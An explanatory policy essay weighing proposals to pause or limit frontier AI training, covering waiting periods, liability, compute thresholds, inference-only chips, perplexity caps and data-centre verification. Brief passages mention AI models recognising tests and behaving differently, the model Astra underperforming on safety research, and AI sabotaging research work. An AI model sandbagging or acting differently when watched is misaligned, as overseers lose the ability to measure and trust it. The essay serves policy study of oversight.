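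The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks these periods are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that Anthropic could no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly a year to a year and a half. Even this assumes that nothing else advances in the meantime. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the proposed waits would allow progress to speed up dramatically.

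A waiting period also doesn't prevent theft of the model or restrict what it might do in other internal work. Whether a rule on internal use could replace a limit on training therefore depends on how well a company can contain and protect a finished model, and after 2026 it is hard to be confident about either.

### Voluntary restraint and liability

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that do not. Amodei's answer is a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice, attracts good recruits because of it, and other companies then copy it. He says that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice influenced their choice, and that those companies then take more interest in it.

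This could work for embedded evaluators or better testing, which burden a company relatively little, but it is less likely to work for a long halt, because the company could lose its place at the frontier. Anthropic has not adopted the 60-to-90-day wait on its own, and Häggström objects that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Amodei himself writes, in a passage Zvi quotes, that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

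Others would rely on the courts. Bullock (2026) describes a libertarian position that governments should enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards, but otherwise leave AI developers alone. Existing law already makes companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness. This gives them a reason to be careful without requiring officials to decide in advance which models are dangerous, a judgment they may be badly placed to make.

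The weakness of liability is that a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a project with a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $200 billion, but the company can lose only its own value, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion. It would therefore have reason to go ahead if the project promised $15 billion in profit. If the harm were human extinction, there would be no court left to award damages. Amodei and Zvi both want to keep liability but think it is not enough alone.

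Weak voluntary restraint and limited liability are good reasons for binding rules, but not specifically for a halt, since rules that set conditions for training or limit its pace can also be binding.

### What the extra time would buy

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models then could not act as coherent agents or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them to learn about the risks of later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do many of the things that worry researchers. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

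The same reasoning counts against a full halt now. If researchers in 2023 learned little because the important systems did not exist yet, researchers during a halt in 2027 might have the same problem with the next generation. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom builds this into a model of when to launch superintelligence. He expects moderate safety progress before human-level AI exists and very rapid progress in the weeks or months afterwards, when researchers can study the real system. Progress then slows as they run out of easy problems. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

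Bostrom's plan requires developers to hold a very capable system safely while they study it. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers can do this, so they would stop earlier. A system that can do much of the work of AI research could speed up its own replacement, and one that can cause a catastrophe through inference is dangerous as soon as somebody runs it. When it is best to pause therefore depends largely on whether a finished model can do serious harm before release.

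Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes a middle position in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He favours rules that apply again at each new level of capability, with a way to approve the next level once developers meet the standard. Researchers could keep working on real systems, and AI could do much of the alignment research. He expects the first few years of restraint to be the most valuable, because researchers will solve the easier problems first. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful about using AI for alignment research, because early systems may not be able to solve the hard problems and people may not be able to trust the systems that can. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

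Häggström illustrates the debate with a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, travelling at 90 kilometres an hour with no idea where the edge is. After Amodei's first essay, Häggström said that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, and after the second he revised the figure to 85. Häggström himself thinks the driver should stop. Senator Bernie Sanders has used a similar image to defend his bill, arguing that easing off the accelerator is not enough when you are racing towards a cliff.

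Slowing down helps a driver if the fog clears in time. Suppose that AI will become dangerous in two years at the present speed. Slowing from 90 to 85 would add about six weeks, while slowing to 50 would extend the two years to 3.6. If alignment researchers need three years to solve the problem, only the bigger slowdown gives them enough time. If they need five, neither does. Häggström is right that a slight slowdown makes little difference in most versions of this example. But his conclusion that only stopping is enough assumes that the research will take a long time or that nobody can tell how long it will take.

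Another objection is that a limit would not reduce the risk even if it had years to work. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, which some people see as a model for AI, failed to stop four more countries from acquiring the bomb. The article also notes that hackers have already used freely available AI models to attack Taiwanese government websites.

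The count of nuclear states is weak evidence because it doesn't show how many countries would have built weapons without the treaty. The article attributes much of the restraint to American military protection, which suggests that a treaty needs other incentives too. The article is right about existing hacking tools, since a limit on training would not remove models that people already have and could only help with more capable models that nobody has trained yet.

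### Who has to prove what

Companies can sell most products without first proving to a regulator that they are safe, but the law requires drug and aircraft manufacturers to show that their products are safe before the public can use them. A limit on training that lasts until developers can establish their systems' values would also put the burden of proof on AI companies. This matters most when the evidence is poor, because the limit would stay in place if nobody could show whether the systems' values were good or bad.

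In June 2026, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to model AI regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Outside assessors would test models above a compute threshold for risks in cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block the release of a model that failed. Carlsmith wants AI companies to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certified that the company had met clear standards. He adds that a domestic AI regulator would not need to control the technology it approves, just as the FAA can certify aircraft without building any.

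The comparison with aviation and medicine fails because those fields have accepted tests. A drug company can test a drug without understanding exactly how it works, by giving it to one group of patients and not to another and counting how many in each group recover or come to harm. Aircraft engineers can calculate the loads on a wing and then bend a real one until it breaks. Unlike a wing, an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. Drug trials also start with a few people, which limits the harm if the drug is dangerous, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system might do irreversible harm the first time it fails.

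Without an accepted test, a strict burden of proof amounts to a halt, because no developer can meet it. A looser burden may let dangerous models through. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's dangers. They fear companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams reports. Bostrom thinks rules that allow development once it meets safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that regulators would struggle to write precise enough standards.

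Drug and aircraft rules also take effect later in development than a limit on training would. A company can build a prototype aircraft before the FAA certifies the design, and a chemist can make a new compound before regulators approve it as a medicine. The comparison therefore supports requiring approval before release better than it supports limiting training. Nuclear materials are a closer match, because governments restrict who may make or hold them at all. Amodei accepts that the most powerful AI systems may soon look more like nuclear materials than aeroplanes, and that they might then need more aggressive rules. By November he had moved some way in this direction. His proposed principles for legislation included risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally.

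Others object to putting the burden on developers at all. Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House AI adviser, said in July 2026 that an agency requiring "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" would slow the AI revolution. Zvi's *AI #176 Part 2* also quotes his view that holding back leading models for even several weeks would probably be bad for American innovation. Krishnan's complaint is reasonable if AI poses no unusual danger, but a few weeks' delay is very minor compared with the harms that Amodei or MIRI have in mind.

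### What delay would cost

The largest potential harm from limiting training is the loss of human lives. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, many of them from diseases and ageing that a safe superintelligence might treat. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If they are right, even a short halt could lead to millions of deaths that AI would have prevented.

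A one-year halt would not necessarily delay every cure by a year. Drug candidates typically take 7 to 8 years to get regulatory approval, and Amodei expects AI discoveries to overload the approval system unless governments reform it. If approval is the bottleneck, some of the discoveries made without a halt would just wait for approval. Scher and colleagues would also allow people to keep using current models and to build safe ones for specific purposes. The medical loss from a halt is therefore the difference between what those models could achieve and what more capable general models would achieve, and nobody knows how large that difference is.

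Investors and workers would lose too. In September 2025 the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that, without data centres and other information-processing technology, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1 per cent in the first half of that year (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). The calculation removes one category of spending, and does not show that the economy would stall without AI. Much of the equipment is imported, and GDP counts only what the country produces.

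A fall in share prices could spread the losses well beyond AI companies. In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, Bivens roughly estimates the effect of a stock-market bubble bursting, supposing that it wipes out $10 trillion of household wealth. People tend to cut their spending by about 2 per cent of such a loss, in this case $200 billion, or roughly 0.65 per cent of GDP. A halt on training need not cause a fall that large, since companies could still sell access to existing models. But many investors are counting on much more capable ones, and a sudden halt could also leave companies with debts and unneeded data centres.

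Scher and colleagues list several drawbacks of their plan. It would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets during inspections. Its centralised data centres and monitoring of researchers could also help authoritarian governments. They think the present course is worse on this last point, since it could leave an aligned superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. Carlsmith takes the danger from international enforcement more seriously. He worries that a body strong enough to restrain the great powers could itself concentrate power, especially if one country or coalition ran it.

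A limit could also leave the world less safe. Bostrom warns that it might push work into secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a halt, creating unused potential (an "overhang") that developers could exploit very quickly once the halt ended. If governments paused too early and nothing bad happened, people might refuse to pause later, when it mattered more.

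### How the verdict depends on the probabilities

MIRI's researchers argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable whatever the benefits. They point out that societies impose strict safeguards on nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. By that standard, no company should be allowed to take that risk.

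Bostrom replies that this assumes the alternative is safe. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a risky operation. The operation may kill the patient, but without it the disease will. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live, and a safe superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is x, launching it immediately increases life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

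That model compares launching now with never launching. If waiting makes AI safer, it is worthwhile as long as the risk falls quickly enough to outweigh the deaths in the meantime. Under Bostrom's formula, the time to launch is when the risk of catastrophe falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). He sets m₀, today's yearly death rate, at 1/40 and m₁, the rate after a successful launch, at 1/1,400, while r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk shrinks by a tenth each year, the threshold is about 19 per cent, so the formula favours launching immediately at a risk of 10 per cent. If the risk halves each year, the threshold is about 3 per cent, and the formula favours waiting a little over a year and a half from the same starting risk.

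Bostrom says that these models count only the interests of people alive today and do not by themselves support any policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes the first restriction because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. He also argues that most people would not accept a substantial chance of everyone dying in return for a much longer life, and he thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Some risk can still be justified when future people are counted, though. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits, and was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent.

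To compare these views, Carlsmith puts an individual's background risk of death at about 0.75 per cent a year, and civilisation's risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent a year. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, delay is worthwhile as long as each year of delay reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is quite easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

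Take a five-year halt as an example. If b is the yearly background risk and p is the risk from AI after the halt, the chance of getting through both is (1 − b)⁵ × (1 − p). Without a halt, it is 1 minus the present risk from AI. Carlsmith's background risks give these results:

| AI risk now | AI risk after five years | Chance of survival without a halt | Civilisation's chance with a halt | An individual's chance with a halt |
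|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 90.0% | 94.5% | 91.5% |
| 10% | 8% | 90.0% | 91.5% | 88.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 90.0% | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 95.8% |

If the halt cuts a 10 per cent risk in half, it benefits both civilisation and the average person alive today. If it cuts the risk only to 8 per cent, it still benefits civilisation but harms the average person more than it helps them. At a starting risk of 1 per cent, even halving the risk barely offsets the halt's harm to civilisation. If the halt pushed development towards less careful companies and the risk rose to 12 per cent, civilisation's chance of a good outcome would fall to 87.6 per cent.

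The result also depends on the background death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5 per cent a year, which Carlsmith thinks is too high. At Bostrom's rate, an individual's chance in the first row drops from 91.5 to 83.7 per cent, and the halt is no longer worthwhile for people alive today. The example leaves out lost income, the quality of life after superintelligence and the harm that enforcement might do.

A 10 per cent risk can justify a halt of several years if alignment research is making real progress, but it does not justify any halt if waiting achieves nothing. Carlsmith concludes that a well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence by several years, but warns against demanding proof of safety before lifting the limit, because each further year of delay brings its own risks.

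But nobody can measure the numbers in the first two columns. If developers could verify their systems' values, they could estimate the risk much better, and a limit would be much less necessary. Scher and colleagues take this uncertainty as a reason to stop early, since developers might otherwise pass the danger point without noticing. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) is more cautious about regulation, and argues that governments should avoid overregulating now but build the capacity to act if necessary.

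These positions overlap in practice. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI, which countries could build before deciding whether to halt. Carlsmith also supports building such a capability early. But it is useful only if governments recognise the danger in time, and Scher and colleagues warn that AI chips will spread and become harder to track while governments wait.

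## What exactly would be limited, and where would the line be drawn?

No inspector can measure how dangerous a future AI system would be, so every proposal limits something easier to measure. Most limit the amount of computation used in training. Others would restrict which chips factories make, how capable models may become before safety research catches up, or how soon a company may use each model to build the next.

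### Limits on computation

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets very low thresholds. According to MIRI's summary, developers could train freely up to 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to send their code, data and a compute estimate to a new international body, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run. The body could examine the model at checkpoints and pause the run if it found something alarming. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. The body could also authorise some specialised runs, such as those for medicine or narrow safety purposes.

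These thresholds are far below the frontier. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4. Training even DeepSeek-R1 would have been illegal under the agreement. Companies could keep running such models but could not retrain them from scratch.

MIRI would also ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Otherwise, a company could keep improving a model trained before the agreement, because post-training can add a lot of capability with much less computation than pretraining. The drawback is that developers also use post-training to correct a model's behaviour, and some of that work would need the body's permission.

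The last threshold, for hardware, would require anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to move it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. Almost all household computers would fall below the threshold.

The hardware threshold makes the computation thresholds harder to break. At 40 per cent of their top speed, sixteen H100s would perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Dividing each threshold by this speed gives the time a cluster of 16 would need to reach it, and the same calculation works for larger clusters:

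| Training computation | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 years | 9½ months | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 5,000 years | 79 years | 9½ months |

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips would need less than three weeks to complete a training run that inspectors should have seen, but five years to complete one that MIRI's agreement forbids. A frontier developer with 100,000 chips would exceed the agreement's limit within one working day. In four months, it would reach about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 400 times the limit.

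Other proposals draw the line much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found compute thresholds in four of them. Besides MIRI's, these are a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti published with colleagues in 2025, two years after his draft treaty. Some of them also limit a cluster's speed, in FLOP per second, which the table converts into H100s:

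| Proposal | Monitoring or licence above | Ban above | Rule on post-training | Rule on cluster speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban above 10²³ FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability | Licence above 100 H100s, ban above 10,000 |
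| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | 10²⁷ FLOP | None given | Licence above 1,000 H100s, ban above 100,000 |

The highest proposed ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest, so the proposals amount to different kinds of policy. A ban at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP would stop frontier training. Sanders and Casar's bill would also set its threshold at 10²⁵. A ban at 10²⁷ might have allowed GPT-6 Astra, unless OpenAI's chips were more than twice as fast as H100s.

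In Miotti and colleagues' plan, the speed limit is stricter than the limit on total computation. Running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, the fastest legal cluster would do only about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year and would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷. The fastest cluster allowed under Aguirre's plan would take nine and a half months. A speed limit gives inspectors time, because a developer who breaks the rules but owns only legal clusters cannot finish a huge run over a weekend.

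The same concern about time motivates an argument for stopping early. In arms control, "breakout time" means how long a state would need to build a weapon once it decided to break an agreement. *AI breakout time* points out that existing models help researchers build their successors, so each stretch of progress takes less time than the one before. Suppose it takes a year to get from 60 to 80 per cent of the way to a dangerous system, and six months to get from 80 to 100. Governments would then have 18 months to discover a violator and respond if they stopped development at 60 per cent, but only six months if they stopped it at 80.

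The help that AI models could give a violator is a good reason to pause before models become more capable, but a weaker reason to set a very low FLOP threshold. Most proposals would leave existing models in use, so a violator could get help from them whatever the threshold for new ones. A low threshold would still help by keeping legal clusters small, so that a violator would have to acquire many more chips before starting.

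A threshold on training computation also misses capability that comes from other sources. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the compute thresholds in existing regulation all ignore inference. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a frontier model while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune an existing smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use more computation on inference. More inference could mean letting the model reason for longer, or having it attempt a problem many times and choosing the best answer. In the paper's example, a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more inference.

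If that example is realistic, a developer could train at MIRI's limit and still get the results of a run 100 times larger, though each answer would take more compute. MIRI's draft partly addresses this gap, because a company would need many chips for that much inference and would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The other compute thresholds in the table address less of it.

Better algorithms weaken any compute threshold, so MIRI's draft would also restrict some research. The restrictions cover more efficient AI chips, ways to spread training across many sites, and methods that would greatly reduce the computation needed for general-purpose models or significantly increase their capability. Research on medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation could continue. The international body could also lower the thresholds as algorithms improved, which would be much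 faster than changing a number fixed in a statute. In an emergency, its director could change the thresholds for up to 30 days without the approval of the governments in charge.

### Limits on which chips factories make

In an October 2026 working paper, academics proposed a ten-year pause that would limit chips. Under this "hardwired" pause, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, says a team of 26 produced the paper. Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, co-wrote it and wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium.

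A chip can be good at inference and bad at training because training involves more kinds of work. During inference, the chip multiplies the input by the model's weights, layer by layer, and can discard most of the intermediate results. During training, it has to keep those results so that it can work backwards through the layers and calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The chip then adjusts all the weights. When thousands of chips share a training run, they also have to exchange results constantly, which requires very fast connections between them.

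A chip designer can leave out or restrict features that only training needs, such as high numerical precision. Suppose a chip can store weights only in steps of 0.1, which may be precise enough to run a finished model. If a training step tries to change a weight from 0.5 to 0.501, the chip rounds it back to 0.5 and the model learns nothing. Engineers can partly work around low precision, so a designer would probably also limit memory and slow the connections between chips.

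The most drastic design builds the weights of one approved model into a chip's circuitry, where nobody can change them. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, who all worked on the October paper, write that such chips already exist but few companies want them, because a new frontier model soon makes them obsolete. With no new frontier models, the chips would stay useful for years.

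The limit would be harder to evade if inference chips could run only approved models. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, because the model makes a very large number of attempts at a task before the developer adjusts its weights. A violator with plenty of general inference chips could use them for the attempts and would need training-capable chips only for the adjustments. Chips that run only approved models would prevent this after the first adjustment, because the changed model would no longer be approved. Krueger adds that such chips could not advance the frontier even if someone stole them or smuggled them abroad.

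The pause could not begin with a complete switch to new hardware, which would take time to design and produce. Fithian told Nautilus that in the meantime governments would have to find and register the vast majority of existing chips and verify that nobody was using them for training. One option is to configure the chips to make training difficult. Once there were enough inference-only chips, governments would phase out the old ones so that nobody could use them to restart the race. People could keep using existing models throughout. Some research could also continue in what Eichengreen and colleagues call scientific preserves, where scientists would use training-capable chips openly under international supervision.

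The authors think this could last ten years or more, mainly because so few companies can make the necessary equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing chips. One machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors. To make its own advanced chips, a state would have to secretly reproduce much of this supply chain. If it used existing chips instead, it would need to run hundreds of thousands of them for months or years to get well beyond Astra, while pretending to do something else. Fithian says that the whole of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

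How long the pause could last depends on how many chips escape registration and how quickly training becomes more efficient. Krueger writes that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips, which would leave at most 20,000 of the roughly 20 million that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. If these were H100s in one cluster running at 40 per cent of top speed, they would take about 19 months to do 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which the 100,000-chip cluster did in four months. In ten years they could do six times as much. That would be enough to repeat today's frontier training, but probably not to go far beyond it unless algorithms improve a great deal. Eichengreen and colleagues make the length of the pause depend on those improvements, and Holliday says the ten-year plan assumes that both the United States and China take part.

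A limit on training alone would let chip factories keep increasing the supply of chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies a pause between the United States and China during which both countries' computing power continues to grow. Neither side's models improve, but the added computing power lets a state that makes a secret advance catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, so the other side has less time to react. In the paper's calculations, halving the cost of monitoring makes cooperation sustainable for almost 32 months, short of the five-year pause it uses as an example, while doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. These results depend on the payoffs the model assumes, but they suggest that a long pause needs some control over hardware as well as training. Under the hardwired pause, the supply of training-capable chips would shrink.

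The durability of the hardwired pause is also a drawback. Politicians could end an ordinary ban with a vote, but ending this one would also require factories to start making training-capable chips again. This protects the pause from a change of government, but it would delay a restart if researchers solved alignment in the third year. And if companies built a model into millions of chips and then discovered that it had a dangerous disposition, they could not correct it by retraining. They could only put filters around the model, use whatever adjustable parts the designers had included, or replace the chips. This is a serious weakness because nobody can yet verify the values of the models that would go into these chips.

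Eichengreen and colleagues also warn that, with no new competitors, the companies that own today's frontier models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. They concede that someone training a small model on one computer may be impossible to detect.

### Gates that depend on safety progress

A conditional gate lets development continue up to a certain level of capability, then stops it until safety research reaches a matching standard. Amodei includes "pacing the frontier" among five principles for AI legislation, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes this as safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models further. For example, a law might forbid training a model that can do most of an AI researcher's job until developers can reliably catch one that sabotages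 its work.

Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold would still apply if a developer found a way to train with much less compute. It would also exempt a large run that produced only a good weather-forecasting model. But nobody can measure a model's abilities before the model exists. A developer could test it at checkpoints during training and stop when it reached the threshold, but some abilities appear only after post-training or with the right tools. Tests can also underestimate a model that does not do its best, as Astra's poorer work on safety research showed.

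In a post on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure that avoids some of these problems. AI companies would agree on common limits, based on "perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he gave neither an initial limit nor a starting date. He warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. As an agreement among companies, it would not be binding unless a law adopted it.

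Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that really came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

If a model gives the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, and a perfect model would score 1, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for developers' models.

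Perplexity has advantages as a basis for a limit. Pretraining improves a model's predictions, which lowers its perplexity, and a better algorithm lowers it further even with the same amount of computation. Developers can also predict perplexity fairly well from smaller runs, so a company would have a good idea before starting a run whether it would cross the limit. This is much harder to know for a capability such as hacking.

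Perplexity is less informative about what happens after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at programming without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and may even worsen them. Extra inference and better tools can also make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. Nobody has established which perplexity corresponds to a dangerous level of capability. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover these gaps, and they would probably include the capability tests that perplexity was supposed to improve on.

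Comparing perplexity across companies would also take care, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 50. If the first has a perplexity of 4, the second has a perplexity of 16, since 4¹⁰⁰ equals 16⁵⁰. Regulators could solve this by measuring perplexity per character. They would also need to choose the text, and a company close to the limit would have a reason to do badly on it. It could leave similar material out of its training data, or adjust the finished model to make its predictions less confident. Assessors would need access to the training process to rule this out.

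### Limits on speed

Some proposals would limit how fast capability grows without capping it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes restrictions on what companies use to develop models, such as computation or AI research assistants, from rules that delay the release of finished models. Only the first kind slows the growth of capability, because a company can use an unreleased model to work on the next one.

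Anthropic CEO Amodei has proposed one such restriction, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successors. Amodei says Anthropic's own 14-day wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During the wait, a company could still use older models to help build the next one.

A 90-day wait therefore usually delays the next generation of models by less than 90 days. Suppose a new model would make research s times as fast. During a wait of w days, the company does w days of work at the old pace, which would have taken w/s days with the new model, so the next generation is delayed by w × (1 − 1/s) days. If the new model doubles the pace of research, a 14-day wait causes a 7-day delay and a 90-day wait causes a 45-day delay. If it makes research ten times as fast, the delays are about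 13 and 81 days. Häggström counted each wait in full, so he credited Amodei's proposal with more delay than it would cause.

The formula also shows an advantage of a waiting period: it has the most effect when a new model would speed up research the most. But the effect cannot exceed the length of the wait, and it shrinks if the company can finish the next generation with its older models before the wait is over. Companies could also avoid the rule by improving their models in steps too small to count as significant. A regulator would have to define "significantly more capable", which brings back the problem of measuring capability.

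Another way to slow research is to leave less computing power for it. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, sets out four options, the first of which is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce the pause is to require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power to run models for customers. If that share were 100 per cent, nothing would be left for training or internal research. The group sees the pause as a stopgap because it is simple to put in place, and would later replace it with more complicated rules that allow training to resume. It recommends choosing only one of the second and third options, and possibly skipping the first.

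A lower minimum would slow companies down without stopping them. If a company used half its chips for customers and half for research and training, a 75 per cent minimum for customers would halve its research computing. But if the company tripled its number of chips over the next year, the remaining 25 per cent would be one and a half times what it originally had for research. A fixed minimum becomes weaker as companies buy more chips, so a regulator who wanted to hold research computing steady would have to keep raising it.

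Even a large cut in computing power might slow progress less than expected. ChinaTalk notes that each step up in capability takes several times as much computation as the last. If the multiple were ten, a company that lost half its computing power would fall back by only about 0.3 of a step, and it would have to lose 90 per cent to fall back a whole step. This is an argument for a very high minimum share if the aim is a substantial slowdown. It also means a moderate share would set the company back relatively little.

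A minimum share also has the benefit of giving customers more access to existing models while research slows down. But it works only if inspectors can tell outside work from the company's own. A developer could set up a friendly customer and have it run research experiments, or real customers might use the models to do AI research themselves.

### Tracking the danger and checking compliance

The measures that are easiest to check are mostly a poor guide to danger:

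| What the rule limits | How closely it follows the danger | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training-capable chips | Loosely, because the same chips can do harmless work | A count of chips and access to a small number of factories |
| Training computation | Fairly well for large pretraining runs, but worse as algorithms improve and inference does more of the work | Records and measurements from data centres |
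| Perplexity | Well during pretraining, poorly afterwards | Access to the model and its training, and an agreed secret text |
| Measured capability | Most directly, if the tests bring out what the model can do | Skilled testers with full access, after at least part of the training |
| Waiting time before internal use | Only through the pace of progress | Records of everything the company uses the model for |
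| Share of computing for customers | Only through the pace of progress | A way to tell customers' work from the company's own |

A government can combine these measures, using a crude one to decide where to look and a better one to decide what to allow. MIRI's draft already works somewhat like this. A large enough cluster has to be in a monitored facility, a large enough run there needs approval, and inspectors can then examine the model during training. Miotti and Aguirre's licences could work in a similar way between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The crude measure needs a low threshold, because a dangerous run that falls below it never reaches the testers. But if the threshold is too low, the testers will spend most of their time on harmless models.

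The combination is only as good as its final tests. If regulators trust those tests, they can set the threshold for a ban high, or have no ban, and decide each case on its merits. Otherwise, they have to rely on the crude measure and leave a wide margin for error. This is probably the best argument for MIRI's very low limits, even though they would forbid many harmless runs. Of these rules, only the gates make further progress depend on understanding models' values better.

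## How could outsiders check the data centres they know about?

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a company declares a data centre with 100,000 H100s that only run finished models for customers. Inspectors have to confirm that all the chips are there and that they do the declared work and nothing else, without learning secrets such as the company's weights, its code and its customers' messages. Inspectors could start counting and guarding the chips now, but most ways of checking what the chips do exist only as designs or laboratory tests.

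### Counting and guarding the chips

The first step is to inspect the data centre in person. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that international inspectors count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips aren't removed. This needs no new technology, only the operator's permission to enter.

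The cameras would need tamper-evident housings and seals, which show if somebody has opened them but don't keep anyone out. A capable state might open a seal and restore it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which describes a design for inspections between rival states, therefore has both sides also monitor the perimeter, who enters the building, and which equipment they touch.

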